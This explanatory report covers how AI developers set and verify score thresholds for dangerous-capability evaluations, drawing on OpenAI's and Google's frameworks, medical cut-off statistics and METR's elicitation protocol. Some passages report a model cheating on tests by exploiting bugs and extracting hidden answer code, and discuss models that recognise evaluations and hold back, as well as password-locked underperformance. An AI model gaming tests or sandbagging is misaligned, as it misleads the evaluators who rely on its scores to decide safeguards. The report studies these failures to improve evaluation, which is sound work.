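# Setting capability thresholds in AI evaluations and checking them on held-out tasks

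## Capability thresholds, score thresholds and why they need separate tasks

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which an AI developer commits to stronger safety measures for a model. These may be tighter security around the model's files, limits on who can use it, or a halt to further development. Developers usually set thresholds for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computer systems, and for the ability to automate AI research. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, most of them with such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve. The frameworks have some legal force, because California requires large developers to publish one and developers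 that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI have to supply one to the EU's AI Office.

A capability threshold is described in words, so developers need tests to judge whether a particular model has reached it. They also need a score threshold, which is the test score they treat as a sign that a model has reached the capability threshold. If the score threshold is too high, developers release dangerous models with ordinary protections, and if it is too low, they put costly restrictions on harmless ones. One way to set it with some confidence is to choose the score on one body of evidence, check it on another, and keep it only if it beats a simple rule that needs no test.

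### From acceptable risk to a test score

Every capability threshold rests on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and a risk threshold makes that judgement explicit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as the maximum acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Other industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year.

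Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which they define as model capabilities, specified in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set these capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm, for example from a model that gives good laboratory instructions to a terrorist group that acquires a pathogen. The company uses the risk model to look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed its limit, and that level becomes a candidate for the capability threshold.

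A model can have a dangerous capability and still pose little risk if few malicious people can access it or if society has prepared its defences. A model can also score highly without having the capability if the test is easier than the real task. Checking a score threshold can show only whether scores reflect the capability, not whether the developer has set the capability threshold itself in the right place.

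### How OpenAI turns a written level into a test result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed public example, and the company still applies it. OpenAI used the April 2025 version to classify GPT-6.1 Terra, a model released in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI is also writing a replacement, as Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

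OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can use tools, without human help, to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at High. For a model at Critical, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

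No automated test can check a description like that directly. OpenAI instead uses "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability, and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. These function as score thresholds, since they are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. Every model that the framework covers takes the automated tests before release, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get the model to do harmful work, outside evaluators, or studies in a biology laboratory. The final determination is based on all the evidence,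 including doubts about how well the tests worked.

OpenAI first warned that its model Astra might be at the Critical cyber level. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it determined in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that the model was at that level.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision (the share of flagged models that really have the capability) and high recall (the share of capable models that the test flags). But the framework's chapter on measurement gives no figures for the indicative thresholds, and it describes no held-out tasks for checking them or simple rule that they have to beat.

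Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar device, the "alert threshold", which may draw on expert assessment as well as test results. Google wants the alert to go off early, with a safety buffer between it and the written level. When a model sets off an alert but Google judges that its capabilities remain far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. This may be sensible engineering, but the model that prompted the change is no longer evidence that the new threshold works, since Google would have chosen the new value with that model's result in view.

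Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI describes what a model can do, while Google's cyber level depends on additional expected harm, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's cyber level. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because the frameworks use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. They favour pairing measurable indicators, so that when a risk indicator reaches a stated value, a matching indicator of safeguard quality must also reach a stated value.

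Late in 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds that all developers could share, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Any such threshold would still need a specific value and evidence linking that value to something dangerous.

### Cases, reference judgements and two sets of evidence

Checking a score threshold requires models whose capability has been established by means other than the score. The reference judgement is the slower, more trusted assessment used to establish it. In biology, this might be a controlled study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. In cybersecurity, it might be a team of specialists spending weeks with the model on a realistic network. Of the practices described above, OpenAI's deep dives come closest to a reference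 judgement.

A reference judgement is a less reliable check on a score threshold if it depends on the score. OpenAI's final determinations draw partly on the automated results, so they will tend to agree with the scores even if the scores are misleading. A fair check would need a judgement made without seeing the score. The check is also less reliable if low-scoring models never get the slow assessment, because a capable model that happened to score badly will go undetected and the threshold will look safer than it is.

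A case is one model in one test configuration, with its score and reference judgement. The configuration matters because scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, surrounding software or further training. OpenAI tests with the strongest available settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what others may get out of the model later.

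A score threshold can misclassify a model in two ways. A miss is a model that has the capability but scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a model that lacks the capability but scores at or above it. Misses lower recall and false alarms lower precision.

The developer then splits the evidence into two sets. The developmental set contains the tasks and cases used to tune the test procedure and choose the score threshold. The verification set contains separate tasks and cases that stay unused until the procedure and threshold are final. This separation can fail without anyone noticing. Tasks that share a template, author, source or environment form a task family, and if a family has members in both sets, the verification set is an easier test than it appears to be. Leakage is any route by which information about the verification set reaches the model or the people tuning the test.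 Even without leakage, related cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Ten versions of one model, for example, may have an effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would be equally informative) closer to two.

Thresholds need separate tasks because they nearly always look better on the data used to choose them than on new data. Take ten models, five with the capability and five without, and a worthless test whose scores are unrelated to the capability. A developer who tries every possible cut-off and keeps the best will, on average, classify about 6.5 of the ten models correctly. On ten new models with the same even split, that cut-off will average five correct, no better than chance. The search picks a cut-off that fits chance patterns in the first sample, and those patterns do not carry over to the second. The same effect inflates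 the results of a good test, though part of its accuracy is real. The inflation grows with the number of options tried, and a developer who also experiments with prompts, tools and scoring rules tries many.

### The procedure in five steps

The numbers below are invented, for a developer with a cybersecurity test.

1. Choose. The developer runs a dozen models on the developmental tasks, obtains reference judgements for all of them, and compares possible cut-offs. Weighing misses against false alarms, it settles on a score of 60%.

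2. Freeze. It writes down the cut-off and everything that could affect a score: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the marking rules. From here on nobody changes them. A protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers part of this step.

3. Verify. It runs the frozen procedure on the verification set, which holds ten new cases. The reference judgements, made without knowledge of the scores, find that three of the ten have the capability. The score threshold catches all three and raises two false alarms.

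4. Compare with a baseline. A baseline rule is a simple rule that the score threshold has to beat, such as treating every model as dangerous. Here that rule would produce no misses and seven false alarms. The score threshold has removed five of the seven errors, so its skill score, the share of the gap between the baseline rule and perfect performance that it closes, is about 0.71. Suppose instead that it had missed one of the three capable models, and that the developer counts a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm. The threshold's errors would then weigh twelve against the baseline's seven, and the developer would do better to ignore the test and protect every model.

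5. Decide. If the threshold has beaten the baseline by enough, the developer puts it to use. If it has not, the developer falls back on the baseline rule or returns to the first step. It cannot nudge the cut-off to 55%, rerun the numbers and declare success, because the verification set would then have helped to choose the threshold. A new attempt needs new verification evidence.

AI developers already do parts of this. OpenAI fixes its indicative thresholds in advance, and both OpenAI and Google attach decisions to their triggers. Verification on separate evidence and comparison with a baseline come from other fields.

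### Held-out tasks and held-out models

"Held out" means kept back from development, and a developer can hold out tasks or models. The two protect against different mistakes.

Testing a model on new tasks shows whether its score carries over. Suppose a model solves 70% of the development tasks but 45% of new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The original score then reflected something particular to the development tasks, perhaps prompts tuned to them or solutions in the model's training data. If the model instead scores 70% on both sets, its score is stable, but that doesn't show that 60% is the right score threshold, because a test of the wrong thing can also give stable scores.

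To check whether a score threshold separates dangerous models from others, a developer needs models that were not used to choose it, including some that have the capability. Testing these models on the old tasks is only a partial check, because the result may depend on those tasks. Testing them on new tasks comes closest to how the developer will use the threshold, which is on models that did not exist when it was set.

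Models are far scarcer than tasks. A team that runs six models on 500 tasks gets 3,000 results, but it still has only six cases for testing whether the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. Highly capable models are scarcer still. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical cyber level, so before September 2026 the company had no model of its own that it considered Critical and could use to see how such a model scores. Any threshold for that level had to be based on weaker models and on argument.

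### Where the idea comes from

Weather forecasters ran into the baseline problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued some 2,800 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts, and about 96.6% proved correct. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, since tornadoes are rare. Finley's forecasts did have some value that raw accuracy didn't show, since he anticipated 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. Forecasters now usually measure skill against a simple baseline, such as the long-run average for the date or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. The terms "developmental" and "verification" also come from weather forecasting, where statisticians fit a formula to one sample of past weather and verify it on another.

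Machine learning researchers divide their data into a training set for the model to learn from, a validation set for comparing versions and settings, and a test set saved for a final measurement. The developmental set serves as both training and validation set, and the verification set corresponds to the test set. The idea of a reference judgement comes from medical testing, where researchers compare a quick test with a slower and more reliable diagnosis of the same patients.

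Methods borrowed from weather forecasting and machine learning only partly fit dangerous AI capabilities. Forecasters can usually check within a day whether a tornado arrived, and a machine-learning test set may hold thousands of labelled images. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may have a dozen cases in all, and the outcome of each is an expert judgement that others can contest.

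## Choosing the score threshold on the developmental set

A developer can choose a score threshold by trying many candidates on models it has already assessed and keeping the one whose mistakes do the least harm. Medical researchers have long set cut-offs for diagnostic tests this way. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) used decision theory to find them, and noted that the right cut-off depends on whether the physician is concerned with harm to health or financial costs.

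The developer first collects its cases, each with a score on the developmental tasks and a reference judgement made without knowledge of the scores. It then sorts the cases by score and tries one threshold in each gap between neighbouring scores, plus one below the lowest score and one above the highest. Moving a threshold within a gap doesn't change which cases fall above it, so 40 cases require at most 41 thresholds.

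For each threshold the developer counts the hits (capable models that score at or above it), the misses, the false alarms and the correct negatives (models without the capability that score below it). The total cost is

cost = misses × cost of one miss + false alarms × cost of one false alarm

and the developer picks the threshold with the lowest total. It should write down the two costs before it sees the counts. With the counts in view, it could look for a pair of costs that justifies the threshold it already wanted.

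### An invented example with 40 cases

Suppose a developer has 40 cases, and the reference judgements find that 16 have the capability and 24 do not. All the numbers are invented. Three candidate thresholds give these results:

| Score threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Cost if one miss equals ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
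| 50% | 15 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 0.65 | 17 |
| 60% | 14 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 0.75 | 23 |
| 70% | 11 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 0.65 | 51 |

The hit rate is the share of capable models that the threshold flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other models that it flags. At the 60% threshold, these rates are 14/16 (0.875) and 3/24 (0.125). The difference between them, 0.75, is the largest of the three thresholds. Medical researchers call this difference the Youden index. Maximizing it is by far the most common way to pick a cut-off in research on depression screening, according to Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*.

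The index implicitly weights a miss more heavily than a false alarm. Each miss lowers it by 1/16 and each false alarm by 1/24, so one miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms. If the developer had instead assembled four capable models and 36 others, one miss would have counted as much as nine false alarms. The weighting depends on which models happened to be available, not on the harm each error would cause.

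If the developer decides that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the 50% threshold is best. Five models scored between 50% and 60%, and one of them has the capability. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% catches that model but adds four false alarms, which is worth doing whenever one miss is worse than four false alarms.

The same arithmetic shows when to abandon the test. Eighteen models scored below 50%, and one of them has the capability. If a miss is worse than 17 false alarms, it is better to flag all eighteen as well, which means treating every model as dangerous whatever it scores. The only alternative would be a threshold below 50% that catches the last capable model with fewer false alarms.

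### How much a miss should cost

A cost ratio also implies a limit on how likely a released model can be to be unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. At a ratio of 10, the developer should protect any model with more than about a 9% chance of having the capability. At a ratio of 100, the limit is about 1%.

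A 1% limit is very hard to meet with 40 cases. Even if none of the eighteen low-scoring models had the capability, the true share among models with such scores could plausibly be as high as 15%. A developer that believes a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm can't justify any score threshold from counts like these. It needs many more cases, or other reasons to think low-scoring models are safe.

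The problem also appears when an evaluator tests a single model repeatedly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a regulator who uses the 100-to-1 ratio and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To rule out a harm rate of one in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 trials that find no harm. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, it needs 92,097. Under existing practice, evaluators can comfortably run the smaller number of trials, but not the larger.

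The share of capable models matters too. In the invented example it is 40%, but a developer may expect a different share among the models it tests next. Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, treats the same problem for a hospital that adopts a cut-off developed at another hospital, where the disease may be more or less common. Her formula for the expected cost per patient is

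expected cost = cost of a miss × share with the disease × miss rate + cost of a false alarm × share without it × false-alarm rate

Suppose that only 10 of the next 100 models will have the capability, and that the miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. If a miss still counts as much as ten false alarms, the expected totals are about 33 at the 50% threshold, 24 at 60% and 35 at 70%. The best threshold moves back up to 60% because a smaller share of models have the capability. But newer models tend to be more capable, so that share is more likely to rise over time, which would lower the best threshold.

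The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* explains that in medicine, a fast-growing disease calls for a cut-off that catches most patients, even if it produces many false positives, while a disease with a risky treatment calls for one that rarely flags healthy people. Extra monitoring of a model's users is a fairly small burden, while halting development is a large one, so a developer that can do either might reasonably set two thresholds on the same test, with the lower one for monitoring.

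### Why the winning threshold looks better than it is

Medical researchers have measured how much searching for the best threshold inflates its apparent accuracy. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated many studies of a test whose true performance they knew. At its best threshold, the test correctly identified 84% of people with the disease and 84% of people without it. When the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each simulated study of 40 people, both estimates were about 90%. With 200 people per study, both were 86%.

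The invented example has forty cases, which is more than a developer is likely to have for a dangerous AI capability. If the simulation is a fair guide, a developer with forty cases should expect its apparent accuracy to be several percentage points too high.

Simulated data might be more regular than real data, so Levis and colleagues looked for the same effect in real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire and treated the pool as the whole population. It had 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. The best cut-off was a score of 8 or higher, which correctly classified 80.4% of the participants with major depression and 82.0% of those without.

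They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and let every sample choose its own best cut-off:

| People in each sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Samples that found the true best cut-off | Average overstatement of the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 200 | not given here | not given here | 4.9 points |
| 500 | not given here | not given here | 2.2 points |
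| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

With 100 people, chance could put the "best" cut-off almost anywhere on the scale. The estimated share of people without depression who were classified correctly stayed within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size. The estimated hit rate was less accurate, partly because it was based only on the one participant in ten who had depression. Capable models are usually scarce too, so a developer who searches for the best threshold is likely to overestimate how many of them it catches, which is the figure the developer most needs to trust.

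Levis and colleagues also applied the cut-off of 8 to every sample without any search. The average error in the hit rate was then less than one percentage point, even in samples of 100, so the search had caused the bias.

To reduce the problem, Leeflang and colleagues tried assuming a particular shape for the distribution of scores, leaving out one person at a time, and smoothing the curve of results. These methods were less prone to bias, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong. Debeaupuis proposes drawing repeated random samples of the patients, choosing the cut-off afresh each time, and penalising methods whose cut-off varies in a region where small shifts change the expected cost a lot. She resamples whole patients rather than individual cells because cells from the same patient are not independent. An AI developer would likewise resample whole models.

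In the invented example, where a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% increases the weighted error total by 28, while lowering it to 50% reduces the total by 6. A developer unsure exactly where to set the threshold would do better to err low. The developer still needs the verification set to measure how the chosen threshold performs on new cases.

### Setting the number without a search

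A developer with few cases can instead choose the threshold in advance by argument. This avoids the bias from searching for a threshold on those cases, though the argument can still be wrong.

The simplest way to choose a threshold is expert judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official worries that software developers at power plants or other critical infrastructure, who have no training in cybersecurity, might use the system to attack their employer. These developers already know how to program and have access to the network. They lack the ability to move from one computer to others on the network while still running malicious code, so this is the capability to test. The example sets the threshold at writing code that does this and causes damage,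 such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

Gekker and colleagues offer the 10% threshold as a working assumption and do not derive it. A low threshold makes some sense because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is about 52%. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders, in which case the attacker gets fewer tries and a higher threshold might be enough.

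They also ask that a capability threshold be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and let experts easily judge from the results whether a model has met it. They want everyone to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute then does much less harm than one over a finished result.

Pattern Labs, the company behind that work, now trades as Irregular and uses 10% in another way. In Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, plots the model's success rate at each level, and defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. Two models can fall to a 10% success rate at the same difficulty even though one solves nearly all the slightly easier tasks and the other solves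 a fifth of them.

A developer might also set the score threshold at the average score of human experts, on the theory that a model as good as an expert could substitute for one. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used scores from published benchmarks to place groups of people on the same scale as AI models. It put average humans at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53.

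The scale is based on little data, since most groups had only two to four scores each. On the same test of graduate-level science questions, one set of experts averaged 81.2% and another averaged 69.7%. A developer that set its threshold at "expert level" could justify either number. The order of the groups also depended on which tests the researchers included. When they included common-sense tests, average humans ranked above the experts, so they left eight of the 38 benchmarks out of the main analysis.

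Matching experts on a test may not mean much. Anterola and colleagues report that experts score about 22% on a test of practical virology knowledge, while leading models score about 52%. Yet trials of whether models help people with the whole process of making a biological weapon have found much smaller and less consistent effects. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level scores on that test as a precondition for concern rather than the trigger.

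### Deriving the threshold from expected harm

The most ambitious approach starts from the harm itself. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it, then add up the differences across all types of attack. They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model, since a model anyone can download exposes the world to more harm than one available only to vetted customers.

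Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, each success costs $50 million, and the developer will tolerate $500 million of added harm a year. If the model affects only the chance of success, that chance can rise by at most five percentage points before the added harm exceeds the limit, because 200 × 0.05 × $50 million is $500 million. To set a threshold, the developer must then find the test score at which a model gives attackers that much help, which this calculation doesn't provide.

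For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that unrestricted public access to one of the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion a year. They say most of the inputs are their own assumptions. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other routine crime, where AI may also help defenders, but the calculation omits that benefit.

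Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figure. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and a model crosses the lowest threshold when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. No model had done this before 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did in April of that year. Anterola and colleagues prefer this to a figure such as 5% because they would have to defend 5% against someone who preferred 3% or 8%.

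They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't meet the threshold. This adds no protection, because with the type of interval they specify, one success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.3%, and any success will therefore meet the threshold. A model can also miss the threshold through bad luck. If it completes the attack one time in five, it will still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

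Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do, so all three terms in the formula come from expert opinion. Cybersecurity researchers, by contrast, can correct their estimates against breach reports and records of known software flaws.

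The available tests don't fill the gap because they mostly measure the stages where an attacker needs information, and models have already reached the ceiling on some of these tests. The harder stages depend on materials, physical equipment and hands-on skill. No single test covers the whole chain, is hard enough for current models and has been validated by outsiders.

Trials with human participants come closest. Anthropic set a threshold in advance at a doubling of participants' scores. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the threshold, and Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues say a future biological threshold should include estimates of how much AI helps at each of the hardest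 stages, but those estimates do not yet exist.

Even with better data, a developer that picks its own inputs has a lot of freedom to reach an answer that suits it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

### Predicting a catastrophe that nobody has observed

The main objection to this approach is that the developer wants to predict a catastrophe but has no past catastrophes to learn from. Unlike a doctor setting a cut-off for a cancer test, who can find out which patients had cancer, a developer can't find out which of its 40 models would have enabled a mass-casualty attack, and it would be deeply wrong to try. On this view, the reference judgements are guesses, and counting hits and misses against them makes them look more precise than they are.

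The usual reply is that a slower, more demanding assessment can stand in for the catastrophe. Harder tests, expert review and trials with human participants provide evidence that a quick automated test does not. If the quick test reliably predicts the results of a slower assessment, that is useful to the developer, who can't run the slower one on every version of every model.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because the substitution changes what the threshold predicts. A threshold tuned to a simulated network attack predicts success in the simulation, which can leave out parts of a real attack. The 32-step attack, for instance, starts from a fixed point of entry, so it doesn't test whether a model can get into the network. A trial with human participants can show whether a model helps them, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. Those quantities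 determine how bad a miss is, so how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms remains a judgement even if the reference judgements are excellent.

Expert review is weaker for biological risk than for cyber risk, because experts can draw on decades of cyber incidents but must reason about biological attacks that have never occurred. Structured discussion can make a panel's estimates of biological risk more consistent, and perhaps make the panel more honest about its uncertainty, but the panel can't correct those estimates against a record of past attacks.

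A stand-in such as a human trial can also share the flaws of the automated test it is supposed to check. Some models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that this might explain the weaker result for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that holds back in the automated test may also hold back in the human trial. The two results would then agree, and the developer would count a false negative as a true negative.

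Developers' own public classifications are also poor reference judgements, because they can reflect caution under uncertainty. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic has written that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These decisions may be sensible, but a score threshold chosen to match them would reproduce past caution.

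Errors in the reference judgements matter most near the threshold, where a single one can change which threshold is best. In the invented example, the case for 50% over 60% depends on the one capable model that scored between them. Suppose a second panel reviews that model and decides it lacks the capability. With a miss still counted as ten false alarms, the total at 50% rises from 17 to 18, the total at 60% falls from 23 to 13, and the developer should now choose 60%. A developer can check for this by reversing each doubtful judgement in turn and recalculating the totals. If the best threshold changes, the developer needs a better assessment of that model before choosing one.

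## Fixing the test procedure before verification

A score threshold applies only to scores produced by the same test procedure the developer used to choose it. If a developer settles on 60% and then gives the next model better software, or marks its answers more generously, 60% no longer indicates the same level of ability. So the developer freezes the whole test procedure along with the threshold.

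### One model, several scores

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show this, although the benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous capability. It is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

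The difference lies in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two best scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

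| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a developer had set a score threshold of 80% on this test, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether Astra crossed it. The table also shows that, with the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, so a developer can't assume that more reasoning will raise the score.

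OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with its GPT-5.6 Sol model. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed both settings. Harness differences also distort comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

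ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A developer worried about misuse has more reason to care about the Provider Adapter results, since malicious users may have those features too. But the developer would then need to choose its threshold using models that were also tested with such features.

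Scoring rules can matter as much as software. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

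METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because it left no data for several long and informative tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

Each rule has some justification. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task or that it can't, and in a cybersecurity test the cheating might itself be worrying. If a developer had set its score threshold at 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it under the standard rule and above it under the other two. A developer that chose the rule after seeing these results could therefore choose whether the model counted as crossing the threshold.

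Fixing a rule in advance prevents a convenient choice later, and METR already had a standard rule. But the rule can still produce a useless number, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

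### METR's protocol of March 2024

METR published an early design for a fixed test procedure in March 2024. It covers AI systems that could carry out substantial harmful tasks without human help, and includes an example protocol and separate guidelines for elicitation.

The evaluators begin with a development set of tasks, and METR suggests using the public part of its task collection. They give the model suitable tools, train it to follow instructions and use those tools, and look at why it still fails. They then fix the most important causes and try again. METR lets them stop once they have dealt with all the easily fixable failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can deal with the five biggest causes instead of every other major type.

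Next, the evaluators run the model on the test set, which can be the non-public part of the collection. METR specifies a computing budget for each task of at least twice the cost of paying a human to do it. The evaluators also need enough runs to tell whether the model is above or below a threshold, which METR judges from a confidence interval.

They then read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

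| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, unless they decided during development to patch that type |
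| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it uses up its budget | Fix it, or leave it if they have already made a reasonable attempt on the developmental tasks |

Evaluators repair spurious failures because someone who stole or misused the model could probably fix them with little effort. A real failure has no obvious fix, so it is better evidence of what the model can do. Trade-offs fall between the two because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another.

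A third-party reviewer can then read the transcripts and check that the evaluators followed the rules. Every failed run needs a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer checks that the evaluators had a valid reason for not fixing the failure. One valid reason is that they tried to fix a real failure on the developmental tasks and couldn't.

Finally, METR combines the results into one score. It groups the tasks into levels by how long they take a human, each covering tasks four times as long as the one before. It then averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages. In one of its examples, the averages are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% from the shortest tasks to the longest, which add up to 3.34. Raising 4 to the power of 3.34 gives a time horizon of about 102 minutes, or about 1.7 hours.

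Evaluators can freeze the procedure and still allow repairs during the final test, because they freeze the rule for making repairs. That rule leaves them a lot of discretion. Suppose a model succeeds in 52 of 100 runs and refuses to finish another 12. The score is 52% if the evaluators treat the refusals as real failures and 64% if they count them as successes. If the threshold is 60%, the outcome depends on how they classify those 12 runs. Ideally, the person who classifies them wouldn't know the threshold or the score so far.

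METR describes several checks for this kind of problem. A score that falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts is a sign of manipulation, since removing spurious failures is meant to reveal ability that they hid. A much higher score on the developmental tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators tuned the model too closely to the developmental tasks. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. Good elicitation should bring out the model's full ability without the password.

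At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later test that claim by looking for one.

METR uses its developmental set only to tune elicitation, whereas the procedure described so far also uses one to choose the score threshold. METR's threshold comes from a separate argument about how much risk is acceptable, what a model with a given score could do, and how much its score might rise with further work. METR didn't feel able to defend any general way of setting the threshold and offered only a cautious one-hour bound. Its non-public tasks can therefore test whether elicitation carries over to new tasks, but not whether a threshold separates dangerous models from others.

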